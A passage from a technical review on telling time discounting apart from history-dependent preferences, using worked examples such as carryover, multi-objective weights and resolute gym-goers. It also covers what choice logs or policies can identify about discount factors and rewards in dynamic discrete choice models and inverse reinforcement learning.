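| Puig: discounting of payments | Delaying both of two payments equally reverses their ranking | Exponential discounting, with the satiation axioms left intact |
| Rozen: compensation | No single extra stream makes an agent with a habit rank all plans like one without | Linear habit formation |
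| Dolgopolov and colleagues: rearrangement | The payment for soup differs between soup, soup, salad and salad, soup, soup | Dependence on frequency alone |

The test of Koopmans's separability is the most general, because no discount function can explain a violation. But a violation does not show whether past consumption creates a habit, causes satiation or only informs the agent about its tastes. Puig rules out the last possibility by assuming that the agent is already familiar with the items.

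A test of Puig's discounting axioms also does not show whether an agent satiates. An agent that passes may still turn down soup because of what it ate yesterday, and one that fails may have no satiation. The observer has to test both sets of axioms to tell which of the four combinations of discounting and history dependence describes the agent.

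## Cases in which both explanations predict the same choices

An observer who could run every test in the last section could tell discounting from history dependence. But observers usually see only a few choices, and an agent of one type can then look like the other. Some agents fit both descriptions, depending on what the observer counts as part of the present situation.

### Consumption that carries over to the next day

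Blavatskyy (2023), in *Intertemporal choice with savoring of yesterday*, models an agent that still enjoys some of what it consumed the day before. A share α of each day's consumption, between 0 and ½, carries over to the next day, and the rest counts at once. On day t the agent therefore enjoys

eₜ = (1 − α)xₜ + αxₜ₋₁,

and it ranks streams by the sum of D(t)u(eₜ). Nothing carries over into day 0. The model treats the final day separately, which we can ignore here. Blavatskyy wanted to explain, among other things, why people like to space out two fancy dinners.

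Suppose α = 0.2, utility is the square root of the grams enjoyed, and the agent discounts exponentially with δ = 0.95. It chooses between 100 grams of chocolate today and 110 grams tomorrow:

- 100 grams today: √80 + 0.95 × √20 = 13.19
- 110 grams tomorrow: 0.95 × √88 + 0.95² × √22 = 13.14

The agent takes the 100 grams. Now delay both rewards by a day and add 100 grams today to each option:

- 100 grams tomorrow: √80 + 0.95 × √100 + 0.95² × √20 = 22.48
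- 110 grams the day after: √80 + 0.95 × √20 + 0.95² × √88 + 0.95³ × √22 = 25.68

The agent now waits, because it will still be enjoying today's chocolate tomorrow, and another 100 grams would add less then.

The quasi-hyperbolic agent from the earlier sections, with β = 0.8 and no carryover, gives the same two answers. An observer who saw only these answers could call both agents present-biased. If the extra first day had no chocolate, the carryover agent would take the 100 grams, while the quasi-hyperbolic agent would wait.

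The carryover agent violates stationarity even though its discounting is exponential, so a model of it needs a weaker axiom. Blavatskyy requires stationarity only for streams that share their consumption on the first two days. Such streams first differ on day 2, when the carryover from day 1 is the same in both, so their ranking depends on D(2), D(3) and later weights. If both streams move a day earlier, the ranking depends on D(1), D(2) and so on. It stays the same if every weight after D(1) is a constant multiple of the weight before it:

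D(t) = D(1)δᵗ⁻¹ for t ≥ 1.

D(0) does not affect the comparison, because after the move both streams have the same consumption on day 0. The axiom therefore does not restrict D(1)/D(0). With δ = 0.95, the agent could have D(1) = 0.95, which is exponential discounting, or D(1) = 0.76, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.8. It could even have D(1) = 0.98 and discount less between today and tomorrow than between later days, which is the opposite of present bias. The weaker axiom permits present bias but does not imply it, so an observer who has found a carryover effect still has to measure D(1).

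Carryover and present bias also resemble each other at the start of a savings plan. Suppose the interest rate exactly offsets δ, and α = 1/3. Until shortly before the final period, the exponential agent's best plan keeps its enjoyment eₜ constant, say at 100. Nothing carries over into the first period, so the agent consumes 150, then 75, 112.5, about 94, and so on. Blavatskyy found such cycles, which die out over time and are larger when α is larger. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with square-root utility, β = 0.8 and no carryover would plan to consume 156 in the first period and 100 in each later one. Because both agents consume heavily in the first period, an observer can't tell their plans apart until the second.

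### One agent with two discount factors

An agent can discount each of its objectives exponentially and still make choices that depend on how much time has passed. Suppose it has two objectives, discounts the first by a factor of 0.9 per period and the second by 0.5, and weights them equally at date 0. At date 3, option P yields 1 unit of the first objective and option I yields 3 units of the second. At date 0, P is worth 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729 and I is worth 0.5³ × 3 = 0.375, so the agent plans to choose P.

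If the agent weights the objectives equally again at date 3, it compares 1 with 3 and chooses I. To keep its plan, it must weight them in the ratio 0.729 to 0.125, which requires knowing that three periods have passed.

The table shows what happens if someone offers the agent P or I for immediate delivery at different dates. The values are those seen from date 0.

| Date of offer | Value of P | Value of I | Agent that keeps its plan | Agent that resets its weights |
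|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | I | I |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | I | I |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | P | I |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.375 | P | I |

The agent that keeps its plan switches from I to P at date 2, although the offer is the same. It has followed one plan throughout, though an observer might conclude that its goals had changed. The agent that resets its weights always makes the same choice when it faces the offer, but at date 0 it would have planned to take P at date 3, so its reversal looks like present bias.

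If an outcome serves both objectives equally, the resetting agent also has a present-biased discount function. Its weight on a delay of t is the average of 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ, which gives 1, 0.70, 0.53, 0.43 and 0.36 for the first five dates. The ratio of each weight to the one before rises from 0.70 towards 0.9, because the impatient objective hardly affects the comparison of distant dates. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) proved the same for groups, showing that a planner who adds up the utilities of people with different discount factors will be present-biased. In *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), they also argued that every Pareto efficient way of combining such people's utilities must be time inconsistent unless it makes one person a dictator. A method is Pareto efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making someone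 else worse off.

Millner and Heal replied that this conclusion assumes time invariance. They proved that a weighted sum of exponentially discounted utilities with different discount factors is time consistent exactly when the weights change with the elapsed time τ as follows:

wᵢ(τ) = wᵢ(0)δᵢ^τ / Σⱼ wⱼ(0)δⱼ^τ.

This is because moving to the next date removes one period of discounting. At date τ, the plan for later dates gives objective i a weight of wᵢ(τ)δᵢ, so the agent will agree with that plan at date τ + 1 only if its new weights are in the same proportions. In the example, the weights at date 3 are 0.854 and 0.146, so P is worth 0.854 and I is worth 0.439. The sum is time invariant if and only if the weights stay constant. If the discount factors differ, the sum cannot both be time invariant and keep the agent in agreement with its earlier plans.

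Millner and Heal show that the changing weights produce the same choices as constant weights on utilities discounted back to date 0. We therefore cannot tell from the choices alone whether the agent's priorities shift every period or whether it always judges from the same starting date.

Millner and Heal argue that a planner should keep evaluating from the original starting date when a decision affects a fixed group of people. In their example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives each of them half. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returns ten years later sees their unequal savings, ignores what Ada has already enjoyed, and gives her some of Bertha's money. A time-consistent planner leaves the original division alone. Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible as a description of successive generations, each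 of which decides by its own views how much oil to extract.

In these examples, the weights depend on how long ago the agent started, not on what it did in the meantime. The agent that keeps its plan is therefore history independent in Millner and Heal's sense, though not time invariant. This fits an earlier result from *The aggregation of preferences* (Zuber, 2011) that combined preferences can be history independent and time consistent only under stringent conditions, including additive individual utilities and a combined value that is linear in them. Our agent meets those two conditions. Its preferences would also be stationary only if the objectives had the same constant discount rate.

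### Why the combined reward depends on the past

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximize a sum of rewards. Designers usually make the reward Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows why this can fail for an agent with several objectives.

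Pitis's example is a procrastinator who either works or plays each day. A day of play gives 0.5 to an objective with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work gives 0.3 to an objective with a discount factor of 0.9. The values of four plans, seen from the first day, are:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

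The agent plays on the first day and plans to work from then on. On the second day it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no Markovian way of combining objectives avoids this problem in general. The proof assumes that the combined preferences follow expected utility, that they are time consistent, and that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever all its objectives are. The method must also work for any objectives, and each objective must be able to affect the result. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with fixed weights.

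The contradiction comes from calculating the value of a delayed reward in two ways. Let w be the weight on work and γ the combined agent's discount factor. One unit of reward for work, delayed by one period, is worth 0.9 under the work objective, and so 0.9w to the combined agent. But the combined agent can also apply its own discount factor to the unit's weighted value, which gives γw. The two results must be equal, so γ = 0.9. The same calculation for play gives γ = 0.5.

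The agent can avoid the contradiction by letting the weights depend on the past. After each period, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. On the procrastinator's second day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent works, as it had planned.

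Pitis describes this agent as having to remember that it has already played. In this example it only needs to know how much time has passed, because the weights shrink at the same rate whether it plays or works. Pitis also allows the discount factor to depend on the state and the action, in which case two histories of the same length can leave the agent with different weights. Even then, the agent only needs to store one running number for each objective, rather than its whole history.

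Pitis does not conclude that an agent should always keep its original plan, because its first-day preferences would then decide everything that follows. One proposed compromise is historical discounting, in which the agent partly resets its weights each period. It keeps a share η of the carried-over weights and takes the rest from the original weights. In the example with P and I, suppose the weights are scaled so that the first objective's weight stays at 1. With η = 0.9, the second objective's weight falls to 0.6, 0.4 and then 0.3 at date 3. Option I is then worth 0.9, so the agent still chooses P. With η = 0.8, the weight at date 3 is about 0.42 and I is worth about 1.25, so the agent abandons its plan. The two agents have the same objectives and discount factors and differ only in how much their earlier weights count.

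### Keeping a plan to go to the gym

An agent's choices can also depend on the past because it sticks to plans that it would no longer make. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines three ways for an agent to handle its own preference reversals. In the paper's example, the agent first chooses between buying a gym membership and going home. If it buys one, it then exercises or goes home, and if it exercises, it enjoys the benefits in the following period. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits and 0 for going home. The agent discounts hyperbolically with D(t) = 1/(1 + t).

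Seen from the start, buying and exercising is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which is better than going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

so it would now prefer to go home. What it does depends on how it plans:

- A naive agent makes the best plan from where it stands and assumes that it will follow it. It buys the membership, makes a new plan and goes home without exercising.
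- A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later choose. It sees that it would pay for a membership and not use it, so it goes home at the start.
- A resolute agent makes the best plan from the start and keeps it. It buys the membership and exercises.

Skalse and Abate prove that the three definitions coincide under exponential discounting. With δ = 0.95, for example, exercising is still worth 12.5 after the agent has bought the membership, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan and needs no resolve to follow it.

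The resolute agent's choice at the gym depends on what it planned earlier. If another resolute agent with the same rewards and discount function unexpectedly receives a free membership today, it makes its first plan now, values exercise at −1 and goes home. The agent that bought its membership one period ago still values the same exercise from that earlier date, at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, and exercises. The choices of naive and sophisticated agents do not depend on earlier plans in this way, because these agents always value the future from the present.

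In another example from Skalse and Abate, an agent chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one period later. A resolute agent that starts at this choice compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it reaches the choice two periods after starting, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3. Its choice between the same options therefore depends on how much time has passed since it started.

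An exponential agent whose past payments affect its preferences could make the same choices as the resolute gym-goer. Suppose it has δ = 0.5 and finds exercise less unpleasant if it has paid for the membership, with a reward of −12 instead of −16. After paying, it values exercise at −12 + 0.5 × 30 = 3, so it exercises. Before paying, it values the whole plan at −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so it buys the membership. If it unexpectedly gets a free membership instead, it values exercise at −16 + 15 = −1 and goes home, as the resolute agent does.

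An observer could distinguish the two agents by promising each a free membership one period in advance. The resolute agent would make its plan when it heard the promise, value exercise at 2 and exercise when the membership arrived. The other agent would go home because it had paid nothing.

### Writing the history into the state

The agents in this section need some record of the past to make their choices, except for those that always plan afresh. If we include that record in the present state, their choices depend only on the state. The table shows what to add to the state for several agents.

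| Agent | Addition to the state |
|---|---|
| Chocolate eater with a craving | Whether it ate chocolate yesterday |
| Blavatskyy's agent | How much it consumed yesterday |
| Puig's agent | The current value of each item |
| Agent with two objectives that keeps its plan | The number of periods since date 0 |
| Resolute gym-goer | The number of periods since it made its plan |

This always works, because in the extreme case we can add the entire history to the state. *HIRL* (2016), which presents a method for inferring rewards in tasks with several subgoals, first defines a state that includes the sequence of all the states the agent has visited, then shortens that sequence to a list of the subgoals the agent has reached. If we don't shorten the history, the number of states grows quickly. An agent that chooses each day whether to eat chocolate has more than a billion possible histories after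 30 days, although its craving depends only on the last day's choice.

A small addition to the state is not always enough to represent a history-dependent reward. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes rewards that depend on the environment's state and the state of a simple machine that records relevant past events. The machine has finitely many states, so it can represent a reward only if the relevant differences between histories fall into finitely many classes. It could record whether the agent ate chocolate yesterday, but it could not represent the agent of Dolgopolov and colleagues over an unlimited time. The value of soup for that agent depends on the exact share of its past choices that were soup, and this share can take infinitely many values.

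Whether a preference counts as history-dependent depends on what the description of the state includes. The past can affect a choice only through something that exists now, such as a craving or an entry in the agent's memory. If the state includes all such traces, no agent has history-dependent preferences, not even one whose experiences have completely changed its tastes.

Once an observer has fixed a description of the state, the distinction can be tested. Suppose the state consists of the options, their delays and what the agent knows. If eating chocolate yesterday changes what the agent chooses in the same state, its preferences depend on history under that description. Adding yesterday's chocolate to the state removes this dependence, but the larger description predicts that chocolate eaten two days ago makes no difference if yesterday's consumption is the same. Blavatskyy's model makes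 the same prediction, but Rozen's does not, because its habit stock includes older consumption.

Results about what rewards can express also assume a fixed set of states. Abel, Dabney, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, take the environment and its states as given and show that there are tasks no Markovian reward can express. They note that allowing rewards to depend on history would raise the question of whether the states must change too. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares ways of specifying an objective. Several, including reward machines and long-run average reward, can each express rankings of behaviour that none of the others can.

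Adding history to the state also does not remove some reversals. The resolute gym-goer becomes an ordinary consistent planner if the state includes the time since it made its plan. Its discount factor is then D(1)/D(0) = 1/2 in the first period and D(2)/D(1) = 2/3 in the second. Exercise is worth −16 + (2/3) × 30 = 4 at the gym, and the whole plan is worth −1 + (1/2) × 4 = 1 at the start, as before.

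The naive gym-goer still plans to exercise and then goes home, even if the state includes everything it has done. It restarts discounting from zero delay each period, so its later choice conflicts with its plan. An observer has to know the plan to see this conflict, because the actions alone, buying a membership and going home, also fit an exponential agent with δ = 0.5 that gets a reward of 1 from buying memberships and never planned to exercise.

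## What recorded choices can identify

An observer often has only a log of an agent's choices and the situations in which it made them, with no plans or payments to compare. Economists analyse such logs with dynamic discrete choice models, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a few options and each pick affects the situations it faces later. The identification problem is whether an unlimited log would determine a single value for the discount factor, or for the effect of past choices.

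### Frequencies reveal differences in total value

In each period the agent is in a state s, which the observer can see. Option k gives utility uₖ(s) plus a random shock that only the agent sees, so the agent does not always choose the same option in the same state. The agent then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend on s and k and that the observer can estimate from the log. Leaving out the shock, the total value of option k is

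vₖ(s) = uₖ(s) + δ E[V(s′) | s, k],

where V(s′) is the value the agent expects from the next period onwards if it chooses well. The agent picks the option with the highest total value plus shock. Under the usual assumption about the shocks, a type-1 extreme value distribution, the share pₖ(s) of occasions on which it picks k satisfies

ln(pₖ(s)/p₀(s)) = vₖ(s) − v₀(s).

Option 0 is the reference option, which can be any option the observer picks. The left-hand side is the log odds of choosing k over option 0. From it, the observer can learn how much more k is worth in total, but not how much of the difference comes from today's utility and how much from the discounted future.

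John Rust showed in 1994 that such data do not identify the discount factor, and Magnac and Thesmar extended the result in 2002. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give a version that doubles as a recipe. Pick any δ from 0 up to but not including 1, and set the utility of the reference option to zero in every state. Then:

1. Read the value differences from the frequencies.
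2. Calculate the value of the reference option, using V(s) = v₀(s) − ln p₀(s).
3. Add the differences from step 1 to get the value of every other option.
4. Subtract the discounted future value from each of these. What remains is the option's utility today.

For each δ, the recipe gives exactly one set of utilities that would lead an agent with that δ to choose with the observed frequencies. Because the model can fit any log, no log can refute it. Abbring and Daljord note that empirical researchers usually set δ to a plausible value, such as 0.95, or assume a functional form for utility that happens to determine δ.

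### A patient and an impatient agent that choose alike

Suppose an agent decides each day whether to eat chocolate, and the state records only whether it ate some the day before. It eats chocolate 50 per cent of the time if it ate none the day before and 80 per cent of the time if it ate some. Skipping chocolate is the reference option, with a utility of zero.

If the agent skips today, tomorrow's state is worth −ln 0.5 = 0.69 more than the value of skipping tomorrow. If it eats today, tomorrow's state is worth −ln 0.2 = 1.61 more than the value of skipping tomorrow. The value of skipping is the same in both states because skipping always leads to the same state. Eating today therefore adds 0.92 to the value of tomorrow, which the agent weights by δ, so its utility from eating must be the log odds of eating minus 0.92δ.

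| | No chocolate yesterday | Chocolate yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which it eats | 50% | 80% |
| Utility of eating, if δ = 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Utility of eating, if δ = 0.95 | −0.87 | 0.52 |
| Eats on an announced last day, if δ = 0 | 50% | 80% |
| Eats on an announced last day, if δ = 0.95 | 29.5% | 62.6% |

The impatient agent cares only about today. The patient agent dislikes chocolate when it has had none, but still eats it half the time because eating now makes tomorrow's chocolate enjoyable. The first row fits both agents equally well. They would behave differently if the shop announced that it would stop selling chocolate after today, because the patient agent would no longer have a reason to acquire the taste.

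In both agents, yesterday's chocolate raises the utility of eating by 1.39. An observer can therefore identify the size of the craving from the log, even though the log contains no information about patience. This depends on setting the utility of skipping to zero in both states. If skipping became unpleasant after a day with chocolate, as in withdrawal, the observer could identify only the combined effect, not how much of it came from greater pleasure in eating and how much from the discomfort of skipping. Abbring and Daljord warn that the choice of reference utility can also change the model's predictions for new situations.

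### Changing the future without changing the present

To find δ, the observer needs a reason to rule out most of the utilities that the recipe produces. Abbring and Daljord formalize one that applied researchers often give informally. If two states offer the same utility today but different prospects, any difference in behaviour between them must come from how much the agent cares about the future. Economists call the assumption of equal current utility an exclusion restriction.

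One example comes from American drug insurance. Insured people paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then paid the full cost until the total reached $5,726. Someone who ignored the future would cut back only after passing $2,510, while someone who looked ahead would cut back earlier if she was close to that limit late in the year. The exclusion restriction is that a given prescription is equally useful to her at two spending levels below the limit.

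Let L(s) be the log odds of choosing option k over the reference option, and let F(s, δ) be the extra future value that k brings, seen from the next period. If k gives the same utility in states s₁ and s₂, and the reference utility is zero in both, then

L(s₁) − L(s₂) = δ [F(s₁, δ) − F(s₂, δ)].

The observer knows the left-hand side and can calculate F from the log for any δ. Only δ is unknown, but it appears on the right-hand side both as the weight on the next period and inside F, where it discounts the periods after that. So the equation can have several solutions.

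Abbring and Daljord construct a case with three states in which the agent chooses an option 50 per cent of the time in one state and 49 per cent in another, a difference of 0.04 in log odds. Both δ = 0.34 and δ = 0.95 produce this difference. The first state offers a larger gain in the next period but smaller gains later. An agent with δ = 0.34 mostly counts the next period, so it gives a low weight to a difference of about 0.12 in future value. An agent with δ = 0.95 also counts the later periods, which cancel most of the gain, and gives a high weight to the remaining 0.04.

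There are finitely many solutions away from δ = 1 if the agent responds to the change of state or if the change shifts next period's prospects in a suitable way. There is at most one solution if taking the reference option for one period erases the effect of today's choice. Rust's study of a manager who replaced bus engines has this structure, because a new engine resets the mileage to zero. But the exclusion restriction would then require a bus to cost the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord call questionable.

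A log with a known end can also identify the discount factor δ. In the last period there is no future to consider, so choices reveal utility directly, and choices in the period before can then reveal δ. This works only if the same state gives the same utility in both periods.

An exclusion restriction can also lead an observer to mistake habit for patience. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, drivers collect reward points when they buy petrol, and a study by Rossi (2018) found that they buy more often as their points accumulate. If points do not affect the current benefit of filling up, the increase shows how drivers discount a reward that is getting closer. But points also count past purchases, so a driver who had got into the habit of using that chain would buy more often too. The two explanations predict different behaviour after the driver claims the reward, because the points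 return to zero while the habit remains.

### Why a memory of one period adds nothing

In *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Schiraldi and Levy (2020) prove that, under their conditions, history dependence itself identifies the discount factor if and only if it reaches back at least two periods.

The chocolate eater shows why one period is too short. If the agent eats today, tomorrow's history is "chocolate yesterday", whatever it did before today. The future value of eating is therefore the same number in both of today's states. An observer can add this number to today's utility of eating in both states, set δ to zero, and get an agent that behaves identically. The craving stays at 1.39, so no assumption about how utility varies with the history can separate the two agents.

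Schiraldi and Levy conclude that the data often do not identify the discount factor in models with simple switching costs, transaction costs or reference points, because researchers typically let these depend only on the last period.

Suppose instead that a craving sets in only after chocolate on two days in a row. A single day of chocolate leaves the utility of eating unchanged, and skipping always has a utility of zero. The log shows the following:

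| Chocolate on the last two days | Days on which the agent eats | Utility of eating |
|---|---|---|
| None yesterday | 50% | −0.19 |
| Yesterday only | 60% | −0.19 |
| Both days | 75% | 0.50 |

The agent eats more often after one day of chocolate than after none, although its current taste is the same. The reason must lie in the future, because eating again today will bring on the craving tomorrow. To find δ, the observer compares two numbers:

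- The log odds of eating rise by ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.405.
- Having the craving tomorrow, rather than just one day of chocolate behind it, is worth −ln 0.25 + ln 0.40 = 0.470.

So δ = 0.405/0.470, or about 0.86. The observer can then calculate the utilities in the last column from δ and the frequencies. An agent with δ = 0 would have eaten equally often in the first two rows.

The calculation needs the assumption that one day of chocolate creates no craving. Without that assumption, an agent with δ = 0 and utilities of 0, 0.41 and 1.10 would fit the table just as well. So the observer must know something about how utility depends on history before using that dependence to measure patience. Schiraldi and Levy require the observer to know one difference in utility between histories, which may be zero, and to have another option, such as skipping in this example, whose utility does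 not depend on the relevant history.

The condition on memory length applies when the observer has no other source of information. In an example from Abbring and Daljord, a firm decides each year whether to serve a market, and it pays an entry cost if it was absent the year before. Last year's choice identifies the entry cost but not the discount factor. The discount factor can be identified if there are also two market conditions with the same current profit but different expected future profits. The entry cost is still needed, because without it the firm could maximize each year's profit separately, and its choices would carry no information about the discount factor.

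### When past choices change the menu

Schiraldi and Levy get a stronger result when past choices affect which options are available but do not affect utility. Suppose a shop refuses to serve anyone who bought chocolate on both of the previous two days. When the shop will serve the agent, the agent buys chocolate 65 per cent of the time if it bought none yesterday and 50 per cent of the time if it bought some. In the second case, buying again means the agent cannot buy tomorrow, and the chance to buy tomorrow is worth −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The log odds of buying differ between the two cases by ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.619, so δ is 0.619/0.693, or about 0.89.

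A one-period rule would again not separate utility from patience. If the shop refused everyone who had bought chocolate yesterday, the agent would be in the same position every time it had a choice. The observer would see only one choice frequency, which different combinations of utility and patience could produce.

The menu can also reveal more about utility than the standard model allows. Schiraldi and Levy prove that the observer can recover the utility of every option in every state, up to one constant, without assuming that some option has zero utility in every state. This requires only that one option is sometimes missing, even if rarely, and that the chance of this varies suitably with the history.

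But an impatient agent with satiation could produce the same 65 and 50 per cent. If yesterday's chocolate lowered the utility of eating by 0.619, the agent would buy less often the next day without considering the shop's rule. The theorem rules this out by assuming that utility does not depend on history at all. Schiraldi and Levy suggest relaxing this assumption by using menus that depend on a longer stretch of the past than utility does.

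For example, suppose that taste depends only on yesterday, and that the shop refuses anyone who has bought on each of the last three days. The observer can compare days after a single purchase with days after two in a row. The agent had chocolate yesterday in both cases, so its taste is the same, but buying today would prevent it from buying tomorrow only in the second case. If it buys 65 per cent of the time after one purchase and 50 per cent after two, δ is again about 0.89. If satiation built up over two days, the comparison would fail, and the observer would need a refusal rule that covers more days.

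The table gives the main results and the conditions specific to each. All the results also assume finitely many states and shocks that add to utility, are independent over time, have a known distribution, and do not affect which state comes next.

| What depends on the history | Additional conditions | What the log identifies |
|---|---|---|
| The menu | The observer sees the menu. An option is available after two histories that lead to different chances of later menus. | δ, if and only if the dependence covers at least two periods. Two periods also suffice for the utilities. |
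| Utility | One option has the same utility after all histories made up of it and a second option. For the second option, the observer knows the difference in utility between two such histories. | δ, if and only if the dependence covers at least two periods. The utilities need further restrictions. |
| The menu, for a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent | There are at least four options. One commits the agent to a single option from the next period on, and another does so from a later date. | βδ, if and only if the dependence covers at least two periods. Three periods suffice for β, δ and the utilities. |

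When a log pools several agents, fixed differences between them can look like habits. Suppose half the agents eat chocolate on 80 per cent of days and half on 20 per cent, and nobody's choice depends on the past. In the pooled log, chocolate follows 68 per cent of chocolate days, compared with 32 per cent of days without chocolate, because most chocolate days belong to the frequent eaters. Schiraldi and Levy extend the menu result to such mixtures, given at least nine periods of data, at least three options and a known number of types. A researcher with a long log of a single agent can avoid the problem.

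### Present bias

Adding β makes identification harder. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) prove that if the agent is sophisticated and the reference utility is set to zero, each pair of β and δ again has exactly one set of utilities that reproduces the log.

Identifying the two unknown parameters, β and δ, requires at least two exclusion restrictions. In a model with three periods, the first restriction applies to the second period. In that period, the agent weighs the present against only one later period, so its response reveals only the product βδ. The second restriction applies to the first period, when the agent also weighs the second period against the third. This comparison depends only on δ because β cancels. The observer can then calculate β.

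With more periods, the two restrictions become two polynomial equations, and several pairs of β and δ may solve both. If the restrictions apply at dates a and b and the last period is T, there are at most (T − a)(T − b) such pairs, unless the equations have a common factor, in which case there may be infinitely many.

Even a unique solution may be of little practical use. Abbring and colleagues found in simulations of the three-period model that a finite sample gives a precise estimate of βδ but much less precise estimates of β and δ separately. The discount weights of three agents show why:

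| Agent | Now | Next period | The period after |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.80, δ = 0.95 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.722 |
| β = 0.844, δ = 0.90 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.684 |
| β = 1, δ = 0.76 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.578 |

All three give the next period the same weight, and the first two differ by less than 0.04 in the weight they give the period after that. Detecting such a small difference despite the random shocks requires a large log. Abbring and colleagues recommend basing the analysis on preference reversals, or on an agent's willingness to restrict its own later options, because ordinary exclusion restrictions capture the defining feature of present bias poorly.

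Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, claims that choice data yield a single solution for β and δ when agents are sophisticated and have a finite horizon. The method assumes that the utility of each option in a given state stays fixed, so any change in choice frequencies over time must come from having fewer periods left. It also requires pairs of actions with equal utility. Tsubota's estimator performed well on simulated data. However, if the recorded state omitted a habit that grew over the same period, the method would attribute the habit's effect to β and δ.

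### Inferring present bias from when an agent finishes a task

Researchers sometimes treat work finished just before a deadline as evidence of present bias. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, asked what completion dates alone can show. In their model, an agent must complete a task by a deadline. Each day it draws a new payoff from a fixed distribution and decides whether to do the task for that payoff or wait. The observer knows the exact probability of completion on each day but not the payoff distribution.

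A patient, time-consistent agent may also delay a task because a later day might offer a higher payoff. Heidhues and Strack illustrate this with a task that must be done within five days, payoffs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and no discounting. On the fourth day, waiting is worth 0, the average payoff on the last day, so the agent does the task if that day's payoff is above 0, which has probability 0.5. On the third day, waiting is worth 0.25, because the agent can take a good payoff on the fourth day and otherwise wait. It therefore does the task only if the payoff is above 0.25, which has probability 0.375. The same reasoning gives probabilities of 0.305 for the second day and 0.258 for the first, so the agent becomes more likely to act as the deadline approaches.

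They then let an imaginary analyst estimate β from these probabilities. The analyst knows that δ = 1 and knows the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, but wrongly assumes they follow another standard distribution. The estimates of β range from 0.561 to 0.819, although the true value is 1. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution, the estimate is about 0.82, and the model fits so closely that a finite sample would give little reason to doubt that assumption.

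In another example, a driver has ten days to pay a parking fine and loses $5 if she doesn't. The daily cost of paying follows one log-normal distribution for a time-consistent driver and a different one for a driver with β = 0.7. Their probabilities of paying differ by less than one percentage point on every day, and both are just over 50 per cent on the last day.

The stronger, general theorem covers any β and δ and any completion probabilities that never fall as the deadline approaches. For each such combination, some fixed payoff distribution gives a sophisticated or fully naive agent with that β and δ those completion probabilities. Completion dates therefore cannot rule out time consistency, even if the observer knows δ. A completion probability that fell as the deadline approached would refute the model as a whole, because no quasi-hyperbolic agent in it behaves that way.

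Unlike in the earlier results, the observer here does not know the distribution of the shocks. Abbring and Daljord report a similar finding by Norets and Tang, who showed that even a model with a fixed functional form for utility is compatible with every discount factor between 0 and 1 if the observer assumes almost nothing about the shocks.

Heidhues and Strack also considered richer data, in which the observer learns what the agent would pay each day to keep the option of waiting. As the days run out, the value of waiting for a good day drops more slowly for a present-biased agent than for one without present bias. In the example with evenly spread payoffs, five days of such data are still almost useless for identifying β, but twenty days narrow it to a small range if the observer already knows that δ = 1.

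### Inferring rewards from a policy

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning. The observer sees a policy, meaning the probability of each action in each state, and tries to infer the reward. Observers commonly assume that the agent follows a softmax rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(bQ), where Q is the action's total value and b measures how consistently the agent picks the better action. The log odds between two actions are then b times the difference in Q. As in the economists' model, the observer can infer differences in total value from the policy, but still has to work out how much of each difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from later rewards.

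The recipe from the start of this section therefore works here too, with one change. A softmax agent values the next state as if it would take the best action there, with no benefit from future shocks. For the chocolate eater, with b = 1 and a reward of zero for skipping, eating adds 1.39δ to future value instead of 0.92δ. If δ = 0, the reward for eating is 0 without chocolate yesterday and 1.39 with it, as before. If δ = 0.95, these rewards are −1.32 and 0.07, rather than −0.87 and 0.52. An observer who chose the wrong model of the agent's randomness would infer the wrong rewards even with the right discount factor.

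Skalse and Abate examine what can be inferred about the reward from the policy of an agent that discounts non-exponentially. They assume the discount function and the environment's dynamics are known, so only the reward is uncertain. They describe that uncertainty as the set of changes to the reward that leave the agent's policy unchanged. No inference method can distinguish two rewards that differ by such a change, however much data it has. They derive this set for softmax versions of the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents, mostly for tasks that are certain to end.

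Their main conclusion is that the policy of a non-exponential discounter generally does not contain enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. This result holds for non-exponential discount functions in general and limits every algorithm that tries to infer the reward from the policy alone.

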